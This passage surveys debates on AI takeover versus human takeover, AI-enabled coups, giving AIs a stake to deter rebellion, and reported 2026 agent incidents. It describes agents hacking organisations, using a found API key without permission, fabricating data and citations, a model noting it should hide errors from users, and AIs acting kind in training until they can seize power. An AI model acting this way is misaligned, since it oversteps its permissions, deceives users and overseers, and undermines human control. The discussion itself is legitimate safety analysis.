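One commenter also objected that we benefit from our neighbours largely because most of them care about us. The commenter estimated that about 1 percent of people are honest and cooperative only when it benefits them, and said that these people already do considerable damage. The commenter shuddered to imagine a world in which 90 percent of people were like that.

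The first reader answered with Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the self-interest of the butcher and the baker, not their kindness. Selfish people still have reasons to obey the law, because they may get caught and they need others to trust them. The reader suggested that if everyone became entirely selfish, charitable giving might fall from 3 percent of national income to nothing, but people would keep trading. The commenter agreed that the baker works for money, but argued that the economy also relies on most people not cheating when they are sure they could get away with it.

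The commenter seems to be right about this. Fear of punishment keeps a selfish baker honest only if the police and judges are hard to bribe. A society can probably cope with many selfish traders, but it needs a fair number of people who will enforce the rules even when they would benefit from not doing so.

Adam Smith's baker sells bread out of self-interest, so his customers must be able to pay. Yudkowsky expects AIs to become so much more powerful than humans that we would have nothing to offer them and no way to defend ourselves. AIs with different goals might then bargain peacefully with one another and leave us out.

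The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger one will trade for land it could simply take. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and only about 3 million in 1960. They could still pull carts as well as before, but engines did the work more cheaply. Unlike horses, people can own land and shares and live on the income. That would protect them as long as the AIs, or whoever controlled the AIs, respected property.

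### Giving AIs a stake

Bargains work best between parties that can still help or hurt each other. While humans and AIs are in that position, Carlsmith would like plans for the future that AIs with different values would have reason, in advance, to help carry out as part of a broadly fair project. He contrasts this with using the labour of possibly unwilling AIs to put human values alone in charge.

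Giving an AI a share of the future might affect whether it rebels. Suppose it can cooperate and receive a guaranteed share, or rebel and get everything if it wins and nothing if it loses. If its share is zero and it cares about nothing else, any chance of winning makes rebellion worthwhile. An AI with satiable values that could get 99 percent of what it wanted from one galaxy would cooperate in exchange for that galaxy unless its chance of winning was above 99 percent. An AI with linear values and a 30 percent chance of winning would want at least 30 percent of the galaxies.

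Giving an AI a stake in the future is therefore a precaution that requires giving up little with some AIs but works poorly with others, and perhaps nobody knows which kind they are dealing with. It also works only if the AI believes the promise, and humans would struggle to convince it if they could delete or retrain it once its work was done.

Carlsmith also thinks that treating others well can make a society stronger. His example is the many European scientists, some of them German, who helped the United States build the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project instead of working for the Nazis. A society known for dealing fairly with AIs might likewise get more willing help from them. But unlike those scientists, an AI that runs on its owner's computers usually can't move to another society.

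In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett is more welcoming to AIs with different values. He would bring them into the legal system and let them have some control of the future, just as he would be happy for human children to have some even though they won't share his exact values. He expects these AIs to be conscious and to think in terms of human social and moral ideas. The comparison with children is a good one if he is right about that, but dangerously misleading if the AIs have only learned to talk like us, because parents can count on their children inheriting a great deal of human nature.

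Carlsmith's proposal would include peaceful AIs that wanted to make paperclips on their own property, but exclude those that wanted to murder people, keep suffering slaves or torture minds in private. In 2008, Yudkowsky advised against creating AIs that matter morally and have different values from ours until we are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees, but he worries that people will create them anyway and need another plan.

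### Agreeing on the next stop

Groups that disagree about where humanity should end up might still agree on what it should do next. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a state of society that is on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. He compares reaching it to lost hikers climbing to higher ground so they can see more before deciding which way to go.

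MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society and aiming straight for it. People have done that since Plato, and later generations have usually found the results appalling. He also rejects solving the most urgent problems one at a time without any larger aim. Many huge problems will come at once as superintelligence arrives, and people will need some way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

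To work out what viatopia would need, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which people have reason to want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. He would also keep many possible futures open and help people reflect on their values.

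The villagers and both groups of builders could all want most of these things, so viatopia is a more promising subject for negotiation than the final use of the galaxies. But anyone who already feels sure how the galaxies should be used loses something by keeping options open. A group that expected to lose influence while everyone else reflected might prefer to claim its galaxies now.

MacAskill also wants the arrangement to be hard to overturn. That would require an institution strong enough to stop any group from seizing the galaxies early, and the groups would need a way to stop that institution from taking the galaxies for itself.

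## Would a human ruler with AI be better or worse than a misaligned AI?

A successful takeover, meaning the seizure of lasting, unchecked power over the world, could leave either a person with AI or an AI acting for itself in charge. Many people who fear AI would prefer the person, since even a bad human ruler probably likes music and wants company. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad, though he presents the argument as a rough note rather than a settled view.

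### Callous people and kind machines

Davidson expects a typical future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a typical human. Selfishness and cruelty often benefited our ancestors, he argues, and still benefit people who can get away with them. An AI company, by contrast, can repeatedly reward a model for kindness, and can monitor its actions and even its reasoning more closely than anyone can monitor a child's. He also found the models of early 2025 more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

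But a typical human wouldn't seize control of the world. Davidson expects the people who would to score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. Some might also be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with alien goals might kill everyone, but it would have no grudges, and its developers would have tried not to make it cruel.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* adds that causing suffering, unlike gaining power, doesn't help with most goals. A paperclip maximizer has a reason to take people's land and atoms, but none to torture them. People, however, hurt one another out of envy, religious zeal or a wish to keep others subordinate.

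How much this matters depends on how bad the worst futures would be. Suppose an AI takeover would leave an empty universe, worth 0. Suppose also that a human takeover has a 60 percent chance of leading to a mediocre future worth 10, a 39 percent chance of one worth 0, and a 1 percent chance of torture on a vast scale. If the torture is worth −500, the human takeover has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 1, which is better than the AI takeover. If it is worth −1,000, the expected value is −4, and the AI takeover is better. I made these numbers up, and nobody has good estimates, but a small chance of extreme cruelty could decide the comparison.

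An indifferent AI could cause suffering too, as people do when they farm chickens. If minds that suffer were useful to it, it might create billions of them.

Davidson raises several points against his own view. Many callous people behave badly to get ahead, so they might behave better once they had everything. And an AI that seized power would have shown that its training had failed in some important way.

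He also expects training to change. Companies increasingly train models on tasks that a program can score automatically, such as writing software. This might give an AI a drive to make constant progress and an aversion to falling behind schedule or doing anything the task doesn't strictly require. An AI that ruled the world with those drives might use most of the future for something worthless to people. Davidson thinks it would probably keep some kindness from the rest of its training, and more if its developers had built it for counselling than for running a warehouse. He suggests training software-writing models among simulated colleagues and customers, so that the models also learn to treat people well.

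### Which agents would seize power?

An invented example shows why it matters that only some agents would seize power. Suppose every possible ruler has a score for how good their goals are by human standards. Human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores have a higher average, 1, because developers train AIs to be kind, and a larger standard deviation, 2, because we know much less about the goals future AIs will have.

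Suppose that only agents with scores below −1 seize power. That is about 16 percent of each group, because −1 is one standard deviation below each group's average. The humans in this 16 percent have an average score of about −1.5, and the AIs about −2.05. Although AIs are better than humans on average, the AIs that seize power are worse than the humans who do, because AI scores are more spread out and more of them are very low.

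Davidson illustrated this point with a graph, then gave reasons to doubt it. One reason is that people also vary enormously. If the human standard deviation were 1.7 instead of 1, the humans who seized power would be as bad as the AIs. If it were 2, they would be worse, at about −2.3.

His other reason is that the graph uses the wrong test. Whether an agent seizes power depends less on its long-term goals than on whether it respects the law, other people's property and their freedom. Someone with good plans for humanity may still be willing to overthrow a government. If willingness to break rules had nothing to do with goals, the agents that seized power would have goals typical of their groups. Humans would average 0 and AIs 1, so the AIs would stay ahead.

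The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that the 16 percent of each group who are most willing to break rules seize power. The result then depends on the correlation between breaking rules and having bad goals:

| Correlation between rule-breaking and bad goals | Average score of humans who seize power | Average score of AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.46 | 0.08 |
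| 0.66 | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −2.05 |

With these numbers, the AIs stay ahead unless the correlation is above about 0.66. The correlation could also differ between the groups. Among humans, the traits that make someone willing to overthrow a government may be much the same as those that make them callous. Developers try to teach an AI both to accept human control and to have good goals, and Davidson thinks the first could fail without the second failing as badly.

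### What AI agents did in 2026

When Davidson wrote his note, people mostly knew AIs as chatbots. Since then, companies have let AI agents work on computers with much less supervision, and some have behaved badly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. OpenAI published six more cases in September and four in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two incidents "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

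Many of the September cases began with an ordinary task. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that was looking up earnings in a California county. The model found someone's API key, a code that gives access to an online service, and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. Another model correctly answered a question about large lakes but needed a web page to cite, so it put its own file on the internet and cited that.

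These cases suggest that an agent can break rules without having terrible goals, since wanting to cite a source isn't sinister. The Swiss experiments on power, in which many leaders broke their own standards, suggest the same about people. So the evidence favours Davidson's view that seizing power would depend more on willingness to break rules than on goals. The AIs still compare better than human rulers because of that assumption.

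But the same cases also make it less certain that AIs start with better values. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in development, wrote notes reminding itself to hide errors from users. Another model wrote that it felt "no obligation to be subservient" to the user. Davidson had counted honesty among AIs' virtues. If the average AI score in the example were 0 instead of 1, the AIs that seized power would be worse than the humans at any correlation above 0.

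OpenAI warned that its reports describe individual incidents and don't show how common such behaviour is, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Most of the September cases happened during development and testing, when companies look for this kind of failure. The cases show that some AIs lie and break rules, but not that AIs do so more than people.

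Companies also reward some bad behaviour, even when they mean to reward only good behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the problems in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including one in which the company trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run.

In that report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. The risk might be low only because the models aren't yet capable enough to do such harm, so the rating doesn't show that they have good values, and it is weak evidence of how they would use unlimited power.

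An AI might behave perfectly in tests and still rule badly. One commenter on LessWrong points out that a clever enough AI would be nice during training whatever its goals, because being nice earns rewards and keeps it out of trouble until it can take over. Another asks what it would mean for Anthropic's model Claude to be only pretending if it stayed kind in every situation that anyone could test. But nobody can test how an AI or a person would behave as ruler of the world, though we at least know what people are like when they have less power.

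### Would anyone survive to change things?

Davidson's title claims only that human takeover *might* be worse. After reading Davidson's note, one LessWrong commenter thought human takeover would probably be better on average, though with a lot of uncertainty. Several others agreed, mainly because people would be more likely to survive a human takeover.

One commenter argues that hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI that took over would have unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to extinction. Another replies that conquerors have usually needed other people. If Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he preferred, this commenter thinks it plausible that he would have killed more than 95 percent of humanity and left the rest with almost no power, which might be little better than extinction. The first commenter sees a huge difference between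 that outcome and extinction, because survivors might eventually build a better world.

This commenter also thinks a ruler would want people around, because once people have enough to eat, most of what they want involves other people, such as being loved, admired or feared. The critic answers that a dictator could satisfy such wishes by making everyone cower, and that AIs could be funnier and more attractive companions than humans.

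Both may be right about different rulers. But sparing humanity would take so little that even a slight preference for having real people around would be enough to keep them alive, though not to make them free or happy.

Human rule might also be easier to recover from, because a human dictator can die or have a change of heart. Critics point out that the dictator could ask a superintelligent AI how to avoid dying and stay in power. This seriously weakens the hope of outlasting a dictator, but the AI could not make the dictator's mind unchangeable unless the dictator wanted that.

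Another commenter expects most of the damage to be local. People who crave power can have terrible plans for those around them, but few have strong feelings about distant galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well. A critic replies that a dictator who wanted to live for as long as physics allows would send out probes to collect all the energy they could reach, leaving none for others to waste. The wish to survive would then give the ruler the same unlimited demand for resources that makes a maximizer dangerous.

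How bad an AI ruler would be depends partly on how hard it is to give AIs the values we intend. If it is fairly easy, an AI that took over might still have mostly decent values. If it is very hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything, and most commenters who expect this would rather have a human ruler. One commenter adds that, for people deciding whether to work on alignment, the useful comparison is between a world that narrowly fails to solve it and one that narrowly succeeds. An AI that narrowly missed the intended values would be more likely to keep some human ones, unless value is so fragile that getting it almost right is worth nothing.

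### Ruling without helpers

Would-be dictators have always needed many helpers. Davidson told Daniel Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a general who stages a coup must convince the rest of the army that he has already won, because soldiers don't want to end up on the losing side. This is why plotters seize radio stations, an idea Davidson takes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Civilian support matters too. In Ghana, one military government became so unpopular that it handed power back.

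Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, that AI could remove the need for these helpers by replacing soldiers with robots and officials with software. A human official may refuse an order, leak it or resign, but an obedient AI would carry it out. The danger is greatest if the AIs are loyal to one person, if that loyalty is secret, or if only a few people can use the most capable systems.

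In one of Davidson's scenarios, tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces. The president says that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as weapons always have. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, and many would refuse to help a president overthrow it, but Davidson isn't confident that the law would require robots to refuse too. With a robot army, the president could gradually stop obeying the courts and send drones to clear protesters, probably without shooting many of them. Davidson thinks it could be enough for 10 percent of the military AIs to be secretly loyal to the president if the other 90 percent did nothing during a crisis.

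A company might be able to do the same. Davidson doesn't know of any arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own weapons. A manufacturer would have needed trained soldiers and the cooperation of rival suppliers, but a single AI company whose systems controlled most weapons might need neither.

Hadshar described a quieter route in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In this scenario, elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of AIs run by large technology companies, and the AIs favour candidates the companies like. Almost nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best payments. A few people decide foreign policy and what to invest in. Most people have lost the power that came from being able to withhold their work.

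She also argued that such rule might last longer than past dictatorships because a government that ruled the whole world would have no rivals. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union.

Davidson told Filan that he would rank AI-enabled coups as the second most important AI risk, after AI takeover. He thinks extra effort on coups would do more good because fewer people work on them. He worries about coups more than about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, partly because many people want power and very few want everyone dead.

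A human takeover could also turn into an AI takeover. If a president wrongly believed that a robot army was loyal and used it in a coup, the AIs would be in a position to take control themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* thinks this is likely, because people attempting a coup would have to trust their AIs and could not easily use other humans to control them. The commenter adds that if the AIs seized a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it, that would be good evidence that AIs do what people want.

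Obedient AI therefore makes an AI takeover less likely, but leaves only the ruler's own character to restrain them. Companies could instead build AIs that refuse to help anyone seize power, or inspect models for hidden loyalties. Hadshar notes that such inspections would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but could also remove a secret switch that a well-meaning company had installed in case a government tried to use its AI to seize power.

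### Should people hand over power willingly?

An AI might not have to seize power if people decided to give it away. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. They argue that if an AI could prevent disasters and cure diseases better than any person, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, to refuse it authority. Supporters compare refusing to insisting on human drivers even if self-driving cars kill fewer people.

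Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for their say in the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. He answered the report the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will, and wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", as NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will'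 Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports. Even if autocrats made better decisions, which he doubts, he thinks people should not give up self-determination for efficiency.

Amodei said that Mills had confused governing a society with completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products as Anthropic. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Castro thinks the executives may disagree less in practice than their language suggests.

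Comparing governments to cars ignores the difference between governing and completing a task. A self-driving car chooses the route, but the passenger chooses the destination, and a government can order the cars off the road. Still, many jobs involve some of both. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that AIs might one day distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. He was very unsure about this and said that the AIs' judgements could come from human values, but the AIs would still be deciding who gets what, which is a large part of governing.

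The computer scientist Boaz Barak criticized this idea in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026). He thinks AIs that provided for people and decided how to reward them would be like parents, and that this is close to a benevolent dictatorship. Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts that AIs will become far more intelligent than people, but denies that people must therefore let either the AIs or a few companies rule them. In his view, the United States has done well for 250 years because of its checks and balances, rather than because its presidents were all saints or geniuses.

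Barak also distrusts the idea that the "good guys" must win control of AI before someone worse does. Governments have often used real threats to justify taking away people's freedom. Soviet spies did operate in America in the 1950s, for example, but he thinks the country gave up too much freedom in hunting them. He would rather spread AI's power widely, and thinks people have to do so from the start, because violent revolutions meant to free people have often ended in dictatorship.

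This answers anyone who takes Davidson's comparison as a reason to choose a dictator. But spreading out AI's power could give many more people dangerous abilities. Barak admits that the risks are real and wants safeguards, but he thinks that trying to remove every risk would fail and destroy liberty. One LessWrong commenter is more worried, fearing technologies that make attacking much easier than defending, and could not think of an adequate government response that didn't look like totalitarian surveillance. The commenter suggests, as one alternative, that people let one another's AIs scan their computers for signs of weapons and report nothing else.

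The same commenter had begun muttering "Claude for President" when frustrated with the government, and asked Claude whether a more powerful version of itself would serve as a guardian of humanity for a fixed term. Claude answered that it would be very reluctant, and would want strict checks on its power and a way to give that power back. Another reader doubted that an AI would stay trustworthy as it became more intelligent. The commenter agreed that nobody could trust an AI that kept learning, and suggested appointing one that couldn't change. Such an AI wouldn't become more ambitious, but it couldn't learn from its mistakes either, so people would still need the power to remove it.
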